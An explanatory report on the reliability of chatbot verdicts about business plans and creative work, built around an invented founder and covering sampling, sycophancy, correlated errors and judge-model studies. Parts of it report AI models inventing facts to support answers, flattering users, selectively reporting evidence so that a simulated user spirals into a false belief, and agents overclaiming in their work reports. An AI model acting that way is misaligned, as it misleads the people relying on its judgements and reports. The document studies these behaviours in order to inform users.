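# How far to trust a language model's verdict on creative and business work

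## What it means to ask a language model for a verdict

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. Many people now ask chatbots to judge work, for instance whether a story is good or a business plan is sound. A verdict is the model's overall judgement, which may be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two versions. Researchers also use language models, called judge models, to grade the output of other models. Much of the evidence about verdicts comes from research on judge models, and only some of it from novelists or founders.

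This report uses an invented example throughout. A founder has written a plan for a subscription business that would deliver weekly meal kits to households in one city. She pastes the plan into a chatbot and asks whether it is any good. The chatbot replies that the plan is promising because households value convenience and subscriptions bring steady income. The next morning she asks the same question about the same plan in a new conversation, and the chatbot replies that the plan is weak because customers cancel early and couriers are expensive. Both replies are well written, and she has to decide whether to leave her job to start the business.

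### How the answer comes about

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. When the reply to the founder reaches the words "This plan looks", the candidates might include "promising", "strong" and "weak", each with its own score.

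*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose that only two words are in play, "promising" with a score of 2 and "weak" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so about one conversation in four continues with "weak". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the split to 88 and 12, and raising it to 2 narrows the split to 62 and 38. Temperature changes how often the less likely word appears, but the model favours "promising" at every setting.

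Whichever word the model produces, it computes everything afterwards from a text that contains that word. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) calls this path-dependence, and notes that it lets a model answer the same question inconsistently even when the context is the same. Sentences about convenience are likely to follow "promising", and sentences about courier costs are likely to follow "weak". These sentences may be a rationale that the model composed after giving the verdict, though the founder will naturally read them as the grounds for it. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which an experimenter tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and to reply only "DONE". If the temperature is zero up to that point, every run is in the same state. If the experimenter then raises the temperature and asks for the number, different runs may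 give different numbers. Those numbers can't have been chosen beforehand, because the runs were identical until then.

*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested how often a model's opening verdict matches its final conclusion. It used four small open models, with 300 comparisons for each in which the model would open with a verdict. Where the final conclusion was readable, it matched the opening in 94.5% to 100% of cases. In the exceptions, the model opened with one option and argued its way to the other.

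That result fits two explanations. The opening word may shape the argument that follows, or a leaning already present in the model may produce both. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found leanings of this kind in five small models answering yes-or-no questions. The researchers predicted each model's final answer from its internal activity just before it wrote any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they pushed that activity towards the opposite answer, the models often switched, and some invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes related behaviour in much larger models, including one that changed its arguments to justify "no" to both of two related questions.

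The text in front of the model also affects its verdict. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a flawed version that pointed the other way, every model switched its answer more than half the time on one of the four tasks. Text the model didn't write can influence it too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed only the labels on pairs of summaries, and both the rankings and the stated reasons shifted towards the labels.

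Many current models write out their working before the visible reply. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 5 does this by default, and the text stays hidden unless the developer asks for a summary. The verdict may therefore be settled long before the founder sees the first word. The working can make a real difference to the answer. In the Cox experiments, the models' early activity predicted their answers less well on logic problems, where reasoning helped them most. But the model also draws the working one token at a time, so two runs can still diverge there.

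### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At temperature zero the selection rule always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should produce identical replies, but often they don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He traces the main cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of the arithmetic affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of the arithmetic. The founder's answer can therefore depend, very slightly, on how busy the server is.

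The company sent one open model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. Of the 1,000 responses, all were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size didn't affect the results, all 1,000 responses were identical.

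Differences this small change a word only when the leading scores are close. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on four models and several kinds of chip, and found that it was significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) infers that if a judge model's vote changes at temperature zero, its scores for the two options are almost equal, which may simply mean that it rates them about the same. A changed vote is weaker evidence of this at ordinary temperatures, since a word with a probability of 27% will turn up fairly often even when another is clearly more probable.

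Few people who ask for a verdict control the model's temperature. Anthropic's models have rejected any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, and according to the company's guide, a setting of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. GPT-5 does not let users set it either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Even specialists can overlook the setting. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-testing tool that left its grader's temperature unset, so the provider applied a default of 1.0 without notice. Some borderline verdicts still changed at zero. An answer that repeated perfectly could still be wrong. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, describe a single output as one draw from a distribution, and point out that fixing the settings only makes the same draw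 repeat.

### Consistency and validity

Consistency and validity are easy to confuse. Consistency is how much repeated verdicts on the same work agree, whether or not they are right. Validity is how well verdicts track what they are meant to measure, such as expert opinion or later success. A chatbot that calls all plans promising, even obviously bad ones, is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts have no validity.

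Milder versions exist in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and showed them pairs of answers in both orders. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts, where 1 is perfect, but still favoured one position. With Qwen 3 8B, the answer in the favoured position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an even-handed judge. A change of verdict caused only by the order of the options is an order effect. If the founder asked such a model to choose between two drafts of her plan, its answer would be consistent but would depend a good deal on which draft she had pasted first.

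Suppose a chatbot scores the meal-kit plan 5, 7, 6 and 8 out of 10 in four conversations, and scores a better plan 7, 9, 8 and 9. The scores are inconsistent enough that comparing one for each plan could put the plans in the wrong order, but the averages, 6.5 and 8.25, rank them correctly. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a real example, in which a judge model scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. As temperature rose from 0 to 1, the typical spread of scores for one response grew from 0.07 to 1.01 points, but the correlation between the average score and the response's true level stayed at about 0.88. The true levels were far apart, which made the ranking easier. The correlation is also for averages of five scores, whereas a user who asks once gets only one of the scattered scores.

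### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user appears to want. The word describes a pattern in the output, not a motive. The most relevant form here is feedback sycophancy, which is judging the same work more kindly or more harshly because of what the user says about it. For example, the founder might get a kinder verdict if she adds that she has already put her savings into the business.

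Researchers also use "sycophancy" for many other behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours by what the response defers to and how openly it does so. The table applies these categories to the meal-kit plan, using invented examples. The numbers show how many papers covered each category, and one paper may count in several.

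| What the response defers to | Openly | By tone, framing or omission |
|---|---|---|
| The user's factual claims | Accepts a wrong courier price because the founder insists on it (44) | Builds on the wrong price without correcting it (11) |
| The user's opinions | Endorses her view that home cooking is about to boom (30) | Gives only the evidence that favours her view (16) |
| The user's abilities or work | Calls the plan brilliant whatever its merits (12) | Quietly holds the plan to a lower standard (1) |
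| The user's feelings | Tells her that her excitement is justified, whether or not it is (11) | Leaves out a fault that would upset her (5) |

Research has concentrated on the top left of the table, but the bottom half poses a greater risk to someone who wants an honest reading of a plan or manuscript. Experts disagree about how much of that half counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, the reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.184 out of a maximum of 1. Unwarranted praise received an average rating of 1.74, while deference through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

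Ye and colleagues point to two tests of sycophancy. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and as the least sycophantic on the other, which measures social behaviour such as validating the user. A developer's announcement that a new model is less sycophantic may therefore not address the founder's worry.

Sycophancy does not explain why the two answers she received differ, because she worded both requests identically. It could still have made both answers too favorable.

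### Three requests in one question

A user who asks "Is it any good?" may want a verdict, a list of faults or a forecast of success, and users often don't distinguish between them. If one reply calls a business plan "promising" because the market is large, and another calls it "weak" because it is unlikely to make a profit in the first year, the two replies hardly contradict each other.

The requests differ in what the founder can check. No fact settles whether a plan is promising, so she can only compare a verdict with other judgements, preferably those of people who know the trade. She can check more of a list of faults, because each item is a claim about the plan or about the world. If the chatbot says the plan contains no figure for courier costs, she can look in the plan. If it says she expects too few cancellations, she can search for the rates that similar companies report. She will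 find it harder to check whether the list is complete or which faults are fatal. The number of faults also means little, because a chatbot asked for faults is likely to list some even when the plan is good.

A forecast can be checked if it specifies an event and a date, such as 1,000 paying subscribers a year after launch. "It should do well" specifies neither. For forecasts given as probabilities, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty give the usual standard that predictions made with 90% confidence should come true about nine times in ten. Checking this takes a long series of forecasts, but the founder has one plan and will see one result, which proves little about whether the stated confidence was right.

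Norman and colleagues provide some evidence that good judge models are easier to tell from poor ones when the items have an objectively correct answer. They measured agreement between judge and label with Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two match and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The 21 judge models ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on items with a correct answer, but only from 0.376 to 0.511 on comparisons where the labels recorded human preference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 on correctness and 0.489 on preference. The older GPT-4o scored higher on preference (0.451) than on correctness (0.309), so having a correct answer does not necessarily make judging easy.

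### Why creative and business work is hard to judge

People's preferences differ, which is part of the difficulty. On the same set of preference comparisons, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.646 between human raters. Those raters were comparing chatbot answers, and stories and business plans leave at least as much room for taste. Two editors may disagree about whether a strong voice makes up for a thin plot. Two investors may agree on every fact about the meal-kit plan but differ over how much risk is worth taking. A model that matches one expert will then disagree with the other, and it is not obvious which expert should be the standard.

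Later results are only a limited check on the verdict, because they come slowly and depend on other things too. The meal-kit business may need two years to succeed or fail, and by then a rival's price cut may have mattered more than anything in the plan. Often there is no result at all. If the founder believes the second answer and drops the plan, nobody will learn whether it would have worked, and if a novel stays in a drawer, no readers can show that the chatbot misjudged it. Mistaken encouragement tends to end in a failure that somebody can see, so it is easier to detect than mistaken discouragement, which usually leaves no evidence.

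## What one verdict, or several, can show in theory

How much the founder can learn by asking again depends on how evenly the chatbot splits between its two verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measures this with the flip rate, which is one minus the majority verdict's share of the runs:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{majority}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $n_{\text{majority}}$ is the number that gave the most common verdict. Suppose the founder asks the chatbot the same question in ten separate conversations, and it answers "promising" six times and "weak" four times. The flip rate is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. With two possible verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 0.5, but a third option, such as a tie, raises the limit to two-thirds.

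A few runs give only a rough estimate of how a model's verdicts split. If the true split is 60–40, three runs will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the model will look perfectly consistent. Two runs will contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 18% if the split is 90–10. The founder's two conflicting answers therefore suggest that the split on her plan is fairly even. They don't show which verdict is more likely, because a 60–40 split in favour of "promising" and a 60–40 split in favour of "weak" are equally likely to produce one of each.

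### Majority votes and the model's usual opinion

More runs can reveal the lean. Suppose that each run independently gives "promising" with probability 0.6. All three of three runs will do so with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two will do so with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so "promising" wins the vote 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of runs $k$, where each gives the majority verdict with probability $p$, the chance of recovering that verdict is

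$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Eleven runs raise the chance of recovering the majority verdict to about 75%, and 101 runs raise it to about 98%. Far fewer runs are enough when the model is less divided. With a 90–10 split, three runs recover the majority verdict 97% of the time. Many real comparisons are closer to that split, and Yagubyan's judge models needed 11 runs on average to match their own 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

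A majority vote over repeated runs gives the model's usual verdict, which may be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published the relevant theorem in 1785, about jurors who vote independently. If each juror is right more often than not, the majority verdict of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right, but if each is wrong more often than not, it is almost certain to be wrong. Suppose the meal-kit plan is weak and the chatbot calls it promising 60% of the time. One run is then right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 runs about 25%, and a majority vote of 101 runs about 2%, so the founder would do better to ask once.

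Confident mistakes of this kind are common even on questions with an answer key. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put finance questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several wordings and scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 wrong results, 60% had an agreement score of at least 0.8. Agreement was still informative. By their counts, about 6% of the high-agreement results were wrong, compared with about 34% of the rest. Agreement was much less reassuring in Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, where the older GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. On most questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong.

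The difference probably has much to do with how accurate the models were. The models in the finance study were right about 91% of the time overall, while GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the science questions. Consistency is good evidence that an answer is correct when the model is usually right, so the founder would first need to know how often chatbots are right about business plans.

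### Errors that averaging leaves in place

The same problem arises when the founder asks for scores and averages them. Suppose that each score misses the one the plan deserves by some error, and that these errors have variance $s^2$. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error. If the errors of any two ratings have correlation $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has an error variance of

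$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the ratings, which contains $k$ variances of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing the total by $k^2$ gives the expression above. As $k$ grows, $(1-r)/k$ shrinks towards zero, but $s^2r$ stays the same however many ratings the founder collects. The table gives the typical error of the average when a single rating is typically off by 2 points.

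| Number of ratings | Independent errors (r = 0) | r = 0.4 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.26 | 1.95 |

Across many plans, repeated runs of one model have correlated errors, even though each run draws its words afresh. The model has a usual score for each plan, and where that score is too high, the scores from individual runs tend to be too high as well. For repeated runs, $r$ is the share of the error variance that comes from this shared error in the usual scores, and only the scatter around those scores averages out.

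*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated this correlation for judge models choosing between two answers. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Those figures describe right-or-wrong verdicts on one difficult test, so they are only a rough guide to scores for business plans. The high Qwen3 correlation explains why taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

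The variance formula also converts a number of correlated ratings into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If the correlation between runs is 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent ratings. At 0.7, they are equivalent to 1.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on their precision and value tend to be remarkably low.

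Asking different models should help if they make different mistakes. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. A founder who wants a second opinion from a chatbot is therefore better off asking another developer's model.

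The formula assumes that all the judges are equally good. If they aren't, a poor one can make the average worse. Suppose one judge has an error variance of 1, another has an error variance of 9, and their errors are independent. The average of their verdicts has an error variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, so the founder would do better to consult the first judge alone.

The formula also leaves out leniency, a judge's tendency to score work higher than qualified people do. Variance measures spread around the average error, so an error common to every plan leaves it unchanged. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) splits a panel's squared error into the square of its average error and the variation around that average. If every judge scores every plan 1.5 points too high, the average of a hundred judges is also 1.5 points too high. The excess cancels when the founder compares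 two drafts, but not when she asks whether a single plan is good enough.

### What praise from a lenient judge is worth

Yes-or-no verdicts can be lenient too. Suppose, for illustration, that one business idea in ten is good, and that a chatbot approves 90% of good ideas and 75% of weak ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, it would approve 90 of the 100 good ones and 675 of the 900 weak ones, or 765 in all. The chance that an approved idea is good would be 90/765, or about 12%, barely above the 10% chance before the verdict. The chatbot would reject 10 good ideas and 225 weak ones, so a rejected idea would have a 10/235, or about 4%, chance of being good.

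This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}{P(\text{approved})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.765} \approx 0.118$$

The rule is easier to apply repeatedly using odds. The founder starts with odds of 1 to 9 that her idea is good. Approval multiplies them by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, and rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. This chatbot's praise is weak evidence because it praises nearly everything. Its criticism is stronger evidence because it is rarer, but still far from conclusive, since the chatbot rejects one good idea in ten.

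A stricter judge that approved 60% of good ideas and 10% of weak ones would miss more good ideas, but its approval would raise the chance that an idea is good from 10% to 40%. Sycophancy makes approval less informative. If the founder mentioned her savings and the chatbot then approved 90% of both weak and good ideas, its approval would leave the chance at 10%.

If one run approves the idea and another rejects it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, which lowers the chance to about 5%. The verdicts don't cancel out because a lenient judge's rejection is stronger evidence than its approval. This calculation assumes the two runs are independent given the idea's quality. Correlated errors make contradictions rarer, but if the correlation is equally strong for good and weak ideas, the result is still 5%. Correlation does make a second approval weaker evidence. Two approvals would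 raise the chance to 13.8% if the runs were independent, but only to 11.9% at a correlation of 0.9.

### When one verdict is enough

Whether the founder should act on a verdict depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose that resigning to pursue a good plan would gain her £200,000 over several years, that resigning to pursue a weak one would cost her £50,000, and that staying in her job would change nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the plan is good, the expected gain from resigning is

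$$200{,}000\,p - 50{,}000\,(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 20%. After an approval $p$ is 11.8%, and she can expect to lose about £20,600 on average by resigning. After a rejection the expected loss is larger. She should stay in her job whichever answer she gets, so the verdict is of no use for this decision, however persuasive it sounds.

One verdict can be enough when a decision is easier to reverse. If her employer would hold her job open for a year, a failed attempt might cost her only £10,000. The threshold would then fall to 10,000/210,000, or 4.8%, which lies between her chances of success after a rejection and after an approval, so the verdict determines whether she can expect to gain by trying. After an approval, she can expect to gain about £14,700, and after a rejection, to lose about £1,100. That loss is so small that a slight error in the assumed rates would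 turn it into a gain.

Another check is worth paying for if it could change the decision and its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose the founder would have to resign after all, but could first sell meal kits to a few dozen households for a month at a net cost of £2,000. Suppose also that 80% of good plans and 10% of weak ones would pass this trial. Of the 765 approved plans, about 72 good and 67 or 68 weak ones would pass, so a pass would raise the chance that hers is good to about 52%, far above the 20% she needs. She has an 18% chance of passing, and resigning after a pass would gain her about £79,000 on average. The trial is therefore worth about £14,400, or £12,400 after subtracting its cost.

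Running the same chatbot again costs almost nothing, but a second approval would still leave her below 14%, so it couldn't justify resigning. Clemen and Winkler's analysis also covers this case, since the value of each further source can fall rapidly when the sources depend on one another.

For small decisions, the first answer is often good enough. If choosing the worse of two newsletter titles would cost the founder £20, and another check would cut the chance of a mistake from 30% to 20%, that check is worth £2, which is probably less than a few minutes of her time are worth.

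### A simulated conversation that feeds on itself

These calculations assume that the founder asks the same neutral question each time. In one long conversation, her reaction to each answer can affect the next answer. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case of this, in which a user becomes almost certain of something false.

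The simulated user starts out 50–50 on a yes-or-no question. Suppose she is the founder, the question is whether the meal-kit business is viable, and the true answer is no. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70% confident that the business is viable, she calls it viable 70% of the time. The chatbot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 0.6 probability of pointing to the truth. It reports one piece to her, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

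In a certain share of rounds the chatbot is sycophantic. It reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents evidence if it has to. In the other rounds it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. In the first version of the model the user assumes every report is honest, so each favourable report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. One favourable report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once she has received 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, her confidence is above 99%.

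As she grows more confident that the business is viable, she says so more often, and the sycophantic replies support that view more often, which makes her more confident still. The chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything, and if her early opinions happen to be correct, the same feedback can push her towards the truth.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and reached 50% when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the user less often than the sycophantic one.

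Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot can still mislead the user by choosing which facts to report. If it has two true pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one supports the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random.

Warning the user also helped. In another version, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. She reached false certainty much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level, she noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. When the researchers combined the two measures, the factual chatbot misled the informed user more often than the one that could make things up, perhaps because selective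 truth is harder to detect.

The paper shows that a spiral can happen without careless reasoning. We can't tell from it how often real users fall into one, because no people took part and the researchers chose plausible values for the starting belief, the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversation rather than measuring them. They regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that reasoner gets information only from the chatbot and never ends the conversation early. A real founder can call a courier company or show the plan to someone who has run a delivery business, and she may ignore much of what the chatbot says.

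In the model's simulations, even a trusting user with a completely sycophantic chatbot reached the false belief only half the time, and a user who began closer to the truth did so less often. Some accounts overstate the model's results, such as United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, which describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

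There is some evidence of this feedback in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined chat logs from people who had developed delusions and found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Those people were selected because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from their logs how often an ordinary request for a verdict leads to a spiral.

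## Experiments that put the same work to a model many times

The calculations so far have used made-up splits between verdicts. Researchers have measured real splits by sending a model the same request many times and counting how often it gave each verdict.

### Identical requests

Mesut Cicek, who teaches marketing at Washington State University, and three colleagues ran the test closest to business judgement. According to the university's *AI gets a D*, they took 719 hypotheses from papers in business journals and asked the free version of ChatGPT whether research had upheld each one, repeating each question in identical words until they had ten answers. ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, when the free model was ChatGPT-5 mini. It was consistently right about only 73% of the hypotheses, and Cicek recalls several on which its answers split five to five. The 73%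 reflects accuracy as well as consistency, because it excludes hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times.

ChatGPT recognised false hypotheses only 16.4% of the time, which means that it called about five out of six of them true. The university compares its accuracy with that of a coin toss, which would be right half the time. A tougher comparison is a judge that always answers "true", whose accuracy is simply the share of hypotheses that are true. Call that share $t$, and let $a$ be ChatGPT's accuracy on the true ones. If the 80% and the 16.4% both describe the 2025 test, then

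$$0.80 = a\,t + 0.164\,(1-t)$$

Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $t$ must be at least 0.636/0.836, or 76%. A judge that always answered "true" would therefore score at least 76% and be perfectly consistent. It would match or beat ChatGPT unless ChatGPT was right about more than 96% of the true hypotheses. If the founder asked ChatGPT whether research supports a claim in her plan, and 76% of such claims were true, an answer of "true" would raise the chance that the claim was true only to about 79%.

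In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three freely downloadable models three times each on sets of texts that people had already rated. They measured how well each model agreed with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers interpret alpha much like Cohen's kappa and usually want at least 0.8. Plain percentages can mislead here because two judges who each pass 95% of items at random will still agree on 90.5% of them.

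| Judge model | Is this summary faithful to the article? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three models were less consistent when choosing the better of two conversations than when checking a summary against its source. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. A model would produce that figure if, on every pair, each run had about a 15% chance of departing from its usual verdict.

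Haldar and Hockenmaier found that taking the majority of three runs raised the models' agreement with human labels on summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. They also switched off random sampling, so that each model always gave its most likely answer. This did not improve accuracy, which was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an ordinary single run. They describe the drop as a drawback, but it is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

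Yagubyan used far more repeats, having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but a minority of very unstable tasks pulled it up, and the median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. Each model had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because a tie counted as a third verdict.

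Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the models scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, which may have caused some of the flips. Both choices probably raised the flip rate. The results are a fair guide for someone choosing between two polished drafts, but a weaker one for someone choosing between a good plan and a bad one. Verdicts tended to be less stable on writing, coding and reasoning tasks than on factual ones, but there were only a few tasks of each kind and the differences were not statistically significant.

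Yagubyan tested how many runs a stable verdict needs by drawing random subsets of the 50 runs and checking how often their majority verdict matched that of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, and 20 runs matched it about 97% of the time. The table shows how the number of runs needed varies by task.

| Tasks | Average flip rate | Runs needed for a 90% match | Runs needed for a 95% match |
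|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 most stable | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| The other 15 | 23.6% | 15 | More than 50 |

The overall figure of 11 runs therefore describes neither group well. Three runs are plenty for a stable task, but even 50 may not be enough to establish the model's usual verdict on an unstable one. The founder got two contradictory answers, which suggests that her plan is one of the unstable tasks.

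Scores vary between runs too. When Yagubyan's models scored each answer separately, the typical spread for one answer was 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. A plan that scores 8 today and 9 tomorrow may not have improved. About 45% of the variation in scores was noise between runs, and the rest reflected differences between the answers. Nearly all of these answers were good, so noise would probably make up a smaller share of the variation for work of more varied quality.

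Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models score each answer from a company's chatbot ten times for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Completeness scores varied most. Some large swings did not show in the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, gave the same accuracy score each time on most questions, but on a few it gave 0 in some runs and 1 in others.

Part of the trouble may be that "complete" has no fixed meaning. In one answer, the chatbot explained why it couldn't supply a diagram the user wanted. Gemini scored the answer 1 for completeness because the explanation was full, and a GPT model scored it 0.5 because it suggested no alternative. Lau had also instructed the models to give 0 to any answer that said it couldn't answer the question, so 0 was arguably the correct score. A founder who asks whether her plan is "complete" or "strong" gives the model even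 less guidance.

### A newer model with evidence to check

Most of these judge models are small or old by current standards. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, repeat its verdicts. They studied AI agents that review a collection of files and then report on what they did. When an agent had left files unread, Claude compared the agent's report with a list of the files it had opened and decided whether the report disclosed the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a full review.

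The researchers gave Claude 774 of these cases eight times each, with identical input. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and the average flip rate was 2.3%. In 43 of the 69 cases with any disagreement, the verdicts differed on whether a report had made a false claim or merely left something out, a distinction that careful people might also find difficult.

This flip rate is about a sixth of Yagubyan's average, but a better model is only one possible reason. Claude's input never changed, whereas Yagubyan's models saw the answers in varying order. Claude also had a list of files to check each report against, and a model that judges a novel's pacing has nothing similar. A low flip rate doesn't require a strong model either, since Yagubyan's much weaker models had a rate of only 2.9% on their 14 most stable tasks.

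### Changing the order or the wording

The order in which a model sees two pieces of work shouldn't affect its verdict. In Yagubyan's experiment, the option labelled A won the majority verdict on 21 of 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the GPT-4o-mini result was statistically significant. Yagubyan interprets it as a preference for whichever answer comes first, but acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of it, because GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in every pair.

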